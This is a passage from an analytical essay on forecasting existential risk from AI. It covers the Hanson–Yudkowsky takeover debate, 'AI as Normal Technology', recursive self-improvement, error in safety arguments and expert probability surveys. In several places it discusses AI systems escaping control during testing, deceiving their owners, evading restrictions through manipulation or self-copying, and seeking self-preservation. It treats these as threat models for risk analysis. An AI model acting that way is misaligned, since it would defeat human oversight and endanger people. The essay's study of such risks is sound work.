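Yudkowsky replied that different problems need different kinds of forecast. Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket before launch because they understand each part precisely. He called this a strong inside view. For a problem that resembles many earlier ones, such as finishing a textbook, he thought people do better with the outside view and should resist explaining why this time will be different. But when the underlying causes change, he thought the outside view fails too, and people argue about which cases count as similar. They are then left with what he called a weak inside view, in which they reason loosely about causes and draw a conclusion only where one side has much more support.

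Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. The trend depends on engineers, who so far have all had human brains. A mind that ran a million times as fast could do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. Yudkowsky expected progress to speed up if such minds replaced human engineers, though he declined to say by how much.

It is hard to disagree with Yudkowsky about the direction, but his dispute with Hanson was about a quantity. Whether one AI takes over depends on how much faster it improves than its rivals and how soon they can copy it, and a method that yields only loose, qualitative conclusions can't determine either. Yudkowsky acknowledged this limitation. He was surprised when Hanson suggested comparing the predictions of Yudkowsky's theory with past growth rates, because it had never occurred to him that his view should produce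 numbers.

Yudkowsky also asked Hanson where the abstractions came from. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because we know what one of its chemicals does to nerves and muscles. The first prediction depends on putting Socrates in the right group. Yudkowsky thought Hanson had nearly assumed his conclusion by grouping human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI together, and asked whether the group was simply "things that do sudden growth speedups". Hanson answered that the list was not arbitrary, because growth economists had spent decades learning to describe sudden speedups in mostly independent systems whose capacity depends on their knowledge.

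Both men had a point. Growth economists have tested their concepts, but the tests, like Hanson's 1998 evidence, all come from economies in which people did the thinking. Yudkowsky's best example was the first molecule that could copy itself, which he described as a break with the past that no extrapolation could have predicted, after some nine billion years in which very little happened. The example shows that extrapolating trends can fail badly. But he admitted that he would probably not have predicted squirrels either, so it doesn't show that reasoning about causes would have succeeded.

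When Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if his growth series failed, Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that it would not continue roughly as before. With that much doubt about the pattern, he needed other reasons to put the probability of a takeover below 1 percent. His main ones were that information leaks and that innovation needs many contributors.

### Which cases belong in the class

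Readers of Overcoming Bias, the blog where Hanson had set out his growth jumps, quickly proposed other lists of relevant events. One commenter, Tim, thought the list should consist of "genetic takeovers", in which a new way of passing on information replaces an old one. On that view, studying farming to learn about AI was like studying gold and lead to learn about neutron stars. Hanson replied that Tim should add data rather than throw it away. Another commenter, Steven, said that people can half-prove anything if they discard enough information.

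The choice makes an enormous difference. Suppose we use how often the first developers of earlier technologies came to dominate everyone else to estimate the chance that the first developer of advanced AI will do so. A common way to avoid estimates of exactly 0 or 100 percent is to add one imaginary case of each outcome to the record.

| Class of past cases | Cases in which the first mover dominated | Estimate |
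|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary inventions | 0 of 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Farming and industry | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| The origin of life, human intelligence, farming and industry | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| The origin of life and human intelligence | 2 of 2 | 75% |

Nobody in this example has made a mistake in arithmetic, and each class has something to be said for it. AI is an invention, it may transform the economy, and it may also produce a new kind of mind. The only way to choose is to decide which features of a case cause the first mover to dominate, and that means using a model of how the process works. So the outside view needs some inside view to get started. (One reader of the blog counted four routes to superintelligence, judged that three of them fitted Hanson's expectations, and concluded that Hanson was right with probability 3/4. Someone who split the fourth route into three would have got 1/2.)

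*Taboo "Outside View"*, a 2021 post on LessWrong, objected that people use the term for several different methods, such as extrapolating trends, drawing analogies, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds strange. The outside view's good record comes mostly from forecasters who used proper reference classes, and the post argued that the other methods should not get credit for it. It sensibly recommended that people name the method they are using. Kahneman's expert knew of many textbook teams that had faced much the same task, whereas Hanson had four jumps spread over 600 million years and was partly extending a trend and partly drawing an analogy. His forecast may still be good, but the outside view's success with the textbook teams is not evidence for it.

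### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) published the best-known recent version of the argument, *AI as Normal Technology*. They proposed treating AI as people have treated electricity and the internet, which they also called normal. They meant the phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to respond. They argued against the picture of AI as something like a separate species that may soon become superintelligent. People most often contrast their essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario published two weeks earlier.

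Their forecast rests on how technologies spread. Somebody invents a method, companies turn it into products, early users try the products, and finally organisations and laws change to make full use of them. Narayanan illustrated these stages with AI programming tools in a talk at the World Bank. Each stage has its own speed limits, and the last is the slowest. When factory owners first got electricity, they swapped steam engines for electric generators and gained little. It took about 40 years to work out that they could send electric power wherever they needed it, and that they should rebuild the factory around the assembly line. If AI follows the same course, even a very sudden improvement will change the economy slowly.

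In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, gave some evidence that adoption was slow. Nearly a year after OpenAI released versions of ChatGPT that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. In surveys of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. These figures undermine the claim that AI is free of the usual delays in adoption, but they go out of date quickly. The first was already outdated, because OpenAI's next model chose automatically when to reason at length, which greatly increased the use of that feature.

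Several replies questioned whether slow adoption makes a technology normal. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accused Narayanan and Kapoor of jumping from the claim that impacts arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. A forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, took them to expect that within a few decades AI systems could replace people in much of what they do, and called "normal" the wrong word for that. The newsletter partly agreed about the word, saying that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, though a less effective one. It also called the thesis almost a tautology for anyone who shares its account of cause and effect.

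The journalist Derek Thompson, who called the essay one of the best and wisest things he had read about AI, raised a more serious objection. He agreed with it about jobs but thought AI's dangers were abnormal, because it can gain abilities that even its developers did not expect. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 that they had always made separate arguments about jobs and misuse. They granted that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their confidence about misuse rested on society's ability to strengthen its defences, which is a question about safety practice.

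This concession matters for existential risk because electricity is a good reference class only where institutions cause the delays, as they do in hospitals and law firms. It is a poor one for an engineered pandemic, or for a system that escapes while its developer is still testing it, since neither depends on organisations changing how they work. Someone can therefore accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about diffusion and remain as alarmed as before.

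### Would self-improvement change the picture?

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, was surprised that the essay said so little about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The newsletter's September 2025 guide answered that improving a system's design can't remove obstacles outside the system. It also admitted in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if somebody achieved recursive self-improvement.

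By July 2026 that qualification, previously in a footnote, had become prominent. In a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, which AI as Normal Technology published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". He gave recursive self-improvement as an example. Yudkowsky had said something similar about Moore's law, that a trend is a fair guide until its causes change. Unlike Yudkowsky, Narayanan thought that self-improvement in a laboratory need not be such a change.

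His reason was that people confuse four kinds of progress: self-improvement, humanlike ability, economic transformation and superintelligence. He argued that none implies any of the others. If a company announced that its AI had built its own successor, the AI might only have tried thousands of small adjustments and kept those that worked, which researchers have automated for years. Or it might really have replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide who improve AI. Even a brilliant machine would have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

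The strength of this argument depends on how much of the work the machine can speed up. If 90 percent of a project is thinking and 10 percent is waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only ten times as fast. Narayanan estimated that coding and debugging make up only about a third of a software engineer's job, and that the rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did that third instantly and the other work stayed the same, engineers would finish in two-thirds of the time, a speedup of 1.5 times. The share of a laboratory's code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much faster the laboratory is working.

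External obstacles are less reassuring about AI's dangers. A machine can't cure cancer without trials, but it could break into a power grid or deceive its owners without being able to cure cancer. Narayanan also pointed out that chaos makes it impossible to predict the weather precisely a year ahead. He thought that surprisingly many tasks have similar limits and that people have nearly reached them. He and Kapoor had suggested election forecasting as an example in their original essay. Alexander thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution on the savannah had brought people to the best possible level. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had missed their point, because people are limited by their learning and tools, and AI is one of those tools. Their reply is fair if people always stay in charge of the AI, but it doesn't address a system that acts on its own. Narayanan himself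 treats keeping people in control as a task that will take hard political work.

A loop of self-improvement may or may not keep going. Suppose the first round adds 1 unit of ability, and each later round adds *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is 0.5, all the rounds together add only 2 units, and if *r* is 0.9, they add 10. If *r* is 1.1, the first twenty rounds add about 57 units, and the total grows without limit. In 2008, Yudkowsky expected this sort of threshold, with a nearly flat curve below it and an explosion above. He gave a compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, as a familiar example of a case below the threshold. A compiler can process its own code and become faster, but repeating the process doesn't keep making it faster.

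A laboratory can hand most of its research to AI without causing an intelligence explosion if each improvement is harder to find than the last. It can also be close to an intelligence explosion while AI still does a modest share of the work. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure how much each gain in ability adds to the next, as well as how much of the work AI does.

### What recent systems can test

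The clearest recent support for Hanson concerns how knowledge spreads among developers. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026 that adversaries, especially states, can match the abilities of the leading AI systems within months because the core techniques are well known. This is roughly what we would expect if information leaks and no developer can get far on its own discoveries. Leaks make it harder for one AI to take over, but they also make dangerous abilities harder to contain and easier for many people to misuse.

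Whether a lead of a few months is harmless depends on how fast the economy is growing. The world economy grows by around 3 percent a year, so being three months ahead is worth less than 1 percent. But Hanson predicted that after the next jump the economy would double in somewhere between a week and a month. Someone who entered that era three months before everyone else would be between 8 and about 8,000 times as far along. Rivals might also copy faster, which would shorten the lead. Still, Hanson's two main claims are in tension, because the faster growth is, the shorter a lead must be to be safely ignored. A commenter on the 2011 debate made a similar point about the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic tests, which would be a very long time in an intelligence explosion.

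Evidence on whether AI can do AI research is harder to interpret. In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues noted that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, that students often build simple operating systems, and that Google had released neither the code nor the records needed to check for copying. They accepted that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck, but it could not show whether agents can produce something new.

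To test that, Narayanan's team gives agents a few thousand dollars and a fairly open-ended research problem that human researchers have addressed in a still unpublished paper. The agents can't look up the answer, and the researchers know the problem well enough to judge the attempt. The team had not released its detailed findings when Narayanan described the project in his July keynote.

The team had already found that, over about two years, the accuracy of leading models on its tests rose sharply while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that scores 70 percent may succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks every time, or it may fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten. A business can use only the first kind of agent without supervision. Low reliability is therefore a good reason to expect slow automation, but it is much weaker evidence of safety,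 because an attacker who can try a hundred times may need to succeed only once.

Forecasts of AI's abilities have also fared differently from forecasts of its effects. *What 2026 Looks Like*, which one of the writers of AI 2027 published in 2021, was eerily accurate about what AI systems would be able to do but mostly wrong about their effects on society, according to the newsletter. One forecast is weak evidence, but it fits the view that people can extend trends in ability fairly well and should use earlier technologies to estimate how long society takes to respond.

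These results are weak evidence about a system more capable than any so far. Suppose one observer thinks no AI could ever take over and another thinks only an AI well beyond today's could. Both expect today's systems not to take over, so neither has reason to change her mind when they don't. Ten more years of safe but weaker systems would not help decide between the two views either, unless the second observer says how capable an AI must be to be dangerous. Developers' leads over their rivals are more informative. If those leads shortened as AI took on more of the research, that would support Hanson's view. If the leading developer began to pull away and each improvement made the next one come sooner, the record of shared progress he cites would no longer be a good guide, even if the economy still looked normal.

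## Can the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe be estimated?

If no past case is similar enough to advanced AI, an estimate of its risk has to come from an argument about how AI will work and what people will do with it. Any such argument may contain a mistake, and when it gives a very small probability of catastrophe, the chance of a mistake can matter more than that probability.

### When the safety argument is wrong

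Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that this is the probability of catastrophe only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

The report puts P(X|A), the probability of X given A, at 10<sup>−9</sup>. In this example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so P(X) is just over 10<sup>−6</sup>, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

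A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cited an analysis estimating that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers, but their arguments can be long. The collider bound that Kent multiplied by the world's population came from an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the yearly risk the physicists had calculated.

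Ord and colleagues divided possible mistakes into failures of theory, model and calculation. Kelvin's error about the age of the Earth was a failure of theory, since nobody yet knew about radioactive heating, while the designers of Castle Bravo had an inadequate model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a failure of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Rechecking the arithmetic would have prevented this loss but not corrected Kelvin's estimate.

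Using several arguments that do not rely on one another is a good way to reduce the chance of error. Physicists did this when critics worried that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. They argued that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it did not, it would have to lose its electric charge to be dangerous, and they argued that it could not. In case both claims were wrong, they showed that a black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million.

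Ord and colleagues admired this work but did not think it settled the matter. They supposed, for illustration, that people would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive, P(not A) × P(X|not A) then had to be below 1.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. If the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw still had to be below 0.15 percent, which they thought too bold to assume without further argument.

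The weak point of their method is that it replaces one difficult number with another, P(X|not A), for which there is usually even less evidence. Whether someone worries about the collider can depend on whether they put this number at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 billion. Critics objected that by this reasoning people should be afraid to drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answered that nobody has a plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil could do this, and that keeping hold of it seems just as likely to be disastrous. The value of P(X|not A) therefore depends on whether there is a believable way for things to go wrong. For the collider, there were a few speculative ones. An AI system more capable than its makers could cause a disaster without any new physics, so it would be hard to defend a value as low as one in a billion.

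The formula is still useful for exposing false precision. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who made the case about black holes, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. If there were a one in a million chance that his reasoning was wrong, and a one in a million chance of disaster if it was, the risk would be 10<sup>−12</sup>, which is still tiny but 10<sup>28</sup> times his figure. A judge deciding whether to let a collider run would learn much more from knowing how thoroughly other physicists had checked the reasoning.

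For AI, correcting for the chance that an argument is flawed matters most to people with extreme views. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who thinks it is effectively zero. Suppose each grants a 10 percent chance that his argument is flawed, and a 5 percent risk of catastrophe if it is. LeCun's estimate would rise from zero to 0.5 percent, and Yampolskiy's would fall from 99 percent to about 90. An estimate that was already 5 percent would not change.

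Ord and colleagues described the problem as new to the study of global catastrophes, but their solution is a general principle. The formula follows from the axioms of probability and applies equally to house fires. It matters more for catastrophes because an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, while the same extra chance of a house fire does not. They also applied the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and people should take the report's one in a billion at face value, the overall estimate is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's.

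### What survivors can learn from having survived

Humanity's survival of every natural hazard so far may be weak evidence that such hazards rarely kill everyone, because if one had, nobody would be here to study it. A bias that arises because only some histories leave anyone to observe them is called an observation selection effect. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this effect makes people underestimate risks such as asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions when they rely on the Earth's own record.

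Suppose 2,000 inhabited planets each have a 50 percent chance of a giant eruption over a million years, and an eruption leaves survivors only 10 percent of the time. About 1,000 planets have an eruption, and people survive on 100 of them, as well as on the 1,000 planets without one. Geologists on only 100 of these 1,100 planets, or 1 in 11, find an eruption in their past. The true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. If eruptions always killed everyone, no geologist would ever find one, however common they were. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that "we should have no confidence" in historical estimates for such events.

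Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The figure of 1 in 11 is what survivors should expect to see if the true chance is 1 in 2. A geologist has to reason in the other direction, from what she sees to the true chance. Long survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and Thomas argues that the supposed correction leaves this evidence out.

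For example, suppose she thinks her planet is equally likely to be violent or quiet. The chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 on a violent planet and 1 in 11 on a quiet one. An eruption again leaves survivors only 10 percent of the time. Her people have survived eleven periods, one of which had an eruption.

| Evidence | Probability on a violent planet | Probability on a quiet planet | Effect on the odds |
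|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for quiet |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% | About 4 to 1 for violent |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for quiet |

The shadow argument uses only the middle row. It leaves out that hardly anyone survives a violent past, though those who do would typically find one eruption in eleven periods. When the geologist includes both her survival and the eruption record, the odds are 72 to 1 that her planet is quiet. The deadliness of the eruptions doesn't affect these odds. She would get exactly the same odds if she threw a coin eleven times, saw one head, and compared a fair coin with one that lands heads 1 time in 11.

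Thomas explains why the analogy with ordinary survivorship bias misleads people. Suppose a researcher looks for ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has died of a heart attack, but this is almost no evidence about the diet, because he would have found ten such people even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all of them had lived to 100, he would have good evidence that the diet was healthy. What the geologist can infer depends on which of these two cases his own resembles.

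To answer it, Thomas imagines an observer on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, who learns that Earth has had a certain number of eruptions, none of them fatal. She could have found a dead planet, so no selection effect excludes fatal eruptions from her evidence, and she can estimate the eruption rate in the ordinary way. A geologist on Earth can know the same facts about both planets. He differs only in knowing that he is the one on Earth, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect his estimate.

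This is persuasive, but it relies on a disputed assumption about people who must work out who they are from the evidence. Fatal eruptions change how many observers will ever exist, and some philosophers think this should affect an observer's credences before she looks at the geological record. Thomas thinks people should match their credences to the known chances in ordinary situations and not worry about the unusual case of someone who has no idea who she is. An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also rejected the correction, although its author was "extremely uncertain".

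If Thomas is right, Taleb and colleagues could reasonably take comfort from the Earth's 3 billion years of survival. His argument also undermines an example in *Probing the Improbable*. Ord and colleagues said that physicists had overlooked this selection effect in a collider's safety argument, and that the collider had run for five years before Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark corrected the error. On Thomas's view, the safety argument needed little correction. But either the physicists or their critics made a mistake about a risk to the whole world, so the example still supports the warning about hidden errors.

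The dispute over the anthropic shadow makes very little difference to estimates of the risk from AI. Ćirković and colleagues noted that deep history generally provides little evidence about man-made hazards, and AI has almost no history. Suppose AI had carried a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in each of the past ten years. People would still have had about a 90 percent chance of surviving, so their survival is very weak evidence against such a risk, whether or not there is an anthropic shadow.

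Humanity's long history does help us compare risks, however. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall estimate that our survival supports a natural extinction risk of 1 in 100 million a year a million times more strongly than one of 7 in 100,000 a year. Thomas thinks this estimate needs no correction. The higher rate would come to about 0.7 percent per century, so anyone who puts the chance of extinction from AI this century at 3 percent is claiming that it is several times larger than all the natural risks combined.

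### Asking experts and forecasters

Some people put the probability at 3 percent. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which lasted for months and included AI experts and superforecasters, who have training and a strong record in forecasting events such as elections and wars. Participants estimated various risks and tried to change each other's minds, and the organisers paid them for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call it the best exercise of its kind and give these estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

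| Group | A quarter of the group were at or below | Median | A quarter were at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The organisers found that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. When people who share their evidence still disagree, they probably started with different probabilities or interpret the evidence differently. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to broader views about the world. A single discovery eight times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't would be enough to bridge the gap between the medians, moving a superforecaster from 0.38 to about 3 percent, but neither group seems to have had such a discovery to show the other.

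It is difficult to decide which group deserves more trust. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the superforecasters, because earlier research found that trained forecasters do better than experts in a subject. That research covered events that happen soon and fairly often, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes. Nobody can learn this way from an extinction forecast for 2100. The tournament therefore rewarded forecasters for predicting what other forecasters would say. This works well if careful thought leads people towards the truth, but the method can also lead them towards whatever number they expect everyone else to give. The published medians may make this more likely in future tournaments.

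Checking the short-term forecasts of people who estimate this probability would help with only part of the question. Someone who correctly predicts when AI will pass a difficult test deserves more trust about how quickly AI will improve, but has not yet shown any skill at predicting whether people could control a system much more capable than existing ones.

A survey of 111 AI experts, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that much of the disagreement is about whether people can control AI. Severin Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for a leading machine-learning conference, and asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements on a scale of 1 to 5. The answers fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own,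 that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Others saw AI as an agent that may escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

The experts agreed on more than one would expect from their estimates. Forty-three percent thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, but 77 percent thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth held both opinions. The widest gaps were between AI safety researchers and everyone else. On the statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, safety researchers averaged 1.29 (close to strong disagreement) and academics averaged 2.93 (almost neutral).

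Only about one person in ten answered the survey, and those who did may have cared unusually strongly about the subject. Fewer than a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single Cambridge fellowship, so the averages for safety researchers are rough. The clusters are still a reason to be cautious about averaging expert opinion. If a hundred experts hold two underlying views, their average depends mostly on how many people with each view replied, and asking another hundred would not make it much more accurate.

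In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates estimated the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent and argued that means are misleading when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 20 percent or 1 in 10,000. Her average is about 10 percent, although she doesn't think the true risk is anywhere near that. If she has to decide today whether to go ahead, 10 percent is still the right number for calculating expected utility. If she can wait, research could be very valuable, because the two figures are so far apart that finding out which is correct might completely change her decision.

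### Starting from survival or from catastrophe

Forecasters often try to make a hard question easier by breaking it into steps and multiplying the probabilities of the steps. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in a report on AI systems that seek power. His first premises are that people will be able to build highly capable AI agents, that they will have strong incentives to do so, and that safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. The remaining premises are that some of these agents will seek power in harmful ways, that they will succeed in permanently disempowering humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

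In 2025 the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne began by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then asked what could prevent it. They give four possibilities, all of which would have to fail for AI to destroy humanity. Technical obstacles might stop AI from becoming powerful enough, people might ban it, powerful systems might have goals compatible with human survival, or people might reliably control systems whose goals are dangerous. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, describes this approach in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, a reply to their article.

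Whether someone starts from the conditions for catastrophe or from the ways to survive may have a large psychological effect on their estimate, although logically it should have none. A sceptic might doubt every confident claim about the future and give each one a probability of 30 percent. If she is asked about four claims that must all be true for catastrophe to occur (that AI will become powerful enough, that nobody will ban it, that it will have dangerous goals and that people will fail to control it), her probability of catastrophe is 0.3<sup>4</sup>, or 0.8 percent. If she is instead asked about the four corresponding ways to survive and gives each of them 30 percent, each has a 70 percent chance of failing, and her probability of catastrophe is 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 24 percent.

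Her answer has changed thirtyfold, and the only difference is which side had the burden of proof. But the two sets of answers contradict each other. In the first conversation she gave a 30 percent chance that AI will become powerful enough, and in the second she gave 70 percent. Under ordinary probability theory she must choose one number, and if she settled on 50 percent for everything, she would get about 6 percent whichever way she counted. Asking for both decompositions is therefore an easy way to check a forecaster, who doesn't have an estimate until she can make her two answers agree.

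Each approach can also mislead by leaving something out. A chain of premises gives the probability of only one route to disaster, so it underestimates the total risk if there are others. An incomplete list of ways to survive makes the risk look too high. If the sceptic thought of a fifth way to survive and gave it a 30 percent chance, her estimate would fall from 24 to 17 percent.

Vredenburgh thinks the model's estimate may be too low for a different reason. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne treat each way of surviving as enough to prevent catastrophe. Vredenburgh argues that this is plausible for a sudden takeover but not for the gradual kind that Kasirzadeh described. AI could stop improving tomorrow and still spread through banks, armies and governments until those institutions were dangerously fragile. If the sceptic thought that 10 percent of the futures she had counted as safe would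 end this way, her estimate would rise from 24 to about 32 percent.

Gradual danger also makes a ban less likely. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne thought an accident was more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban. Vredenburgh agrees for sudden risks, but her comparison with banking shows why the warning may not come in time for gradual ones. For decades banks held less and less cash in reserve. When one ran short it could borrow from another, so no failure prompted stricter rules until the whole system had become vulnerable. Even for sudden risks, the accident would have to be bad enough to cause a ban and mild enough for humanity to survive, and a forecaster's estimate should include both conditions.

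Vredenburgh shows that Taleb and colleagues' point about repeated risks also affects estimates. Two officials could agree that each release of a slightly better system carries its own 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction and still give estimates nearly a thousand times apart, because one is estimating the risk from the next release and the other the risk from a series of a thousand.

### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

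Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody should base public policy on these estimates. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can count similar past events, which requires a reference class, and they think AI has none that is useful for estimating the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system. She can derive the probability from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids by studying thousands of small impacts and extrapolating to large ones. Or she can ask people to trust her judgement. They call estimates based on judgement alone "feelings dressed up as numbers".

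*Extinction Risks from AI* supports their complaint about theory. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) considered the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme by an arbitrarily powerful AI, would lead to human extinction. They took no position on whether the claim is true, but asked what a mathematical model would need to contain to help test it. Things people care about, such as being happy or alive, could not be basic elements of the model, because part of the worry is that nobody can define them precisely. A model in which the AI simply chose between buttons marked "help" and "harm" would leave out this problem. The model would also need to include outcomes that represent extinction, and an AI that could take apart almost anything in its environment and had some realistic way around the restrictions people place on it, such as manipulating others or copying itself.

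Each of these conditions makes the model more complicated. But to prove anything, experts must also work out the best strategy for each goal, which they can usually do only in simple models such as small games. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggested that current scientific methods may be unable to show whether the danger is real, though they accept that a model too complicated for proofs could still be useful for experiments. Their argument explains why Hibbard and Yudkowsky could not settle their dispute with examples of smiling faces. It also applies to anyone who wants to prove that powerful AI will be safe, since that proof would need an equally complicated model.

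The case against relying on judgement is that a track record cannot show who is good at estimating rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the exact probability of everything they predict. One always reports that probability. The other does too, except that she reports 1 percent for anything less likely than that, even an event with a one in a million chance. With a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to tell from their scores, with 95 percent confidence, who was better.

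This is a good reason not to trust the difference between 1 percent and one in a million, but a weaker reason to distrust the differences people actually argue about. If AI experts gave each of 1,000 events a 3 percent chance and superforecasters gave each a 0.38 percent chance, the experts would expect 30 to happen and the superforecasters about 4, and we could tell from the count which group was closer. But there are not 1,000 events that resemble human extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends mainly on the lack of a reference class.

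They also give several plausible reasons to think that published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules penalize a forecaster without limit if something she called impossible happens, which encourages her to choose the upper end of her range. They leave aside the reasons why estimates might be too low, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their numbers. That may be a fair rule for a political debate, but we can't use it to judge whether 3 percent is too high.

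Their strongest argument is about political legitimacy. They believe a government that restricts what people may do must give reasons that reasonable people could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason. A company forbidden to publish its AI model could fairly ask for more justification than a median forecast. They therefore favour policies that would be helpful even if the risk were negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development.

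A reader commented beneath the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, which is also a claim about the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe. If nobody can estimate such probabilities well enough to justify restrictions, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase the risk. The reader suggested that good policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

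Refusing to estimate does not avoid the problem either, because, as Price observed about risk management, doing nothing is often one of the options. Suppose a safety measure would do as much harm to society as a million deaths and would remove a fifth of the risk of extinction. With 8 billion people alive, it is worth adopting if the risk is above 1 in 1,600. A government that rejects it because of that harm is acting as though the risk were lower, even if it has never published a number. It could have other reasons for rejecting the measure, such as respect for people's freedom, and the legitimacy argument is a serious reason of this kind. But its decision then depends on how much weight it gives to freedom, and a probability would show how much harm that choice might do.

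Comparing estimates with a threshold also makes rough estimates more useful. The median AI expert and the median superforecaster in the tournament differed by a factor of eight, but both put the risk well above 1 in 1,600. Both would have the same reason to adopt the measure, without having to settle whose number was right. Their disagreement would matter a great deal if the threshold fell between their estimates.

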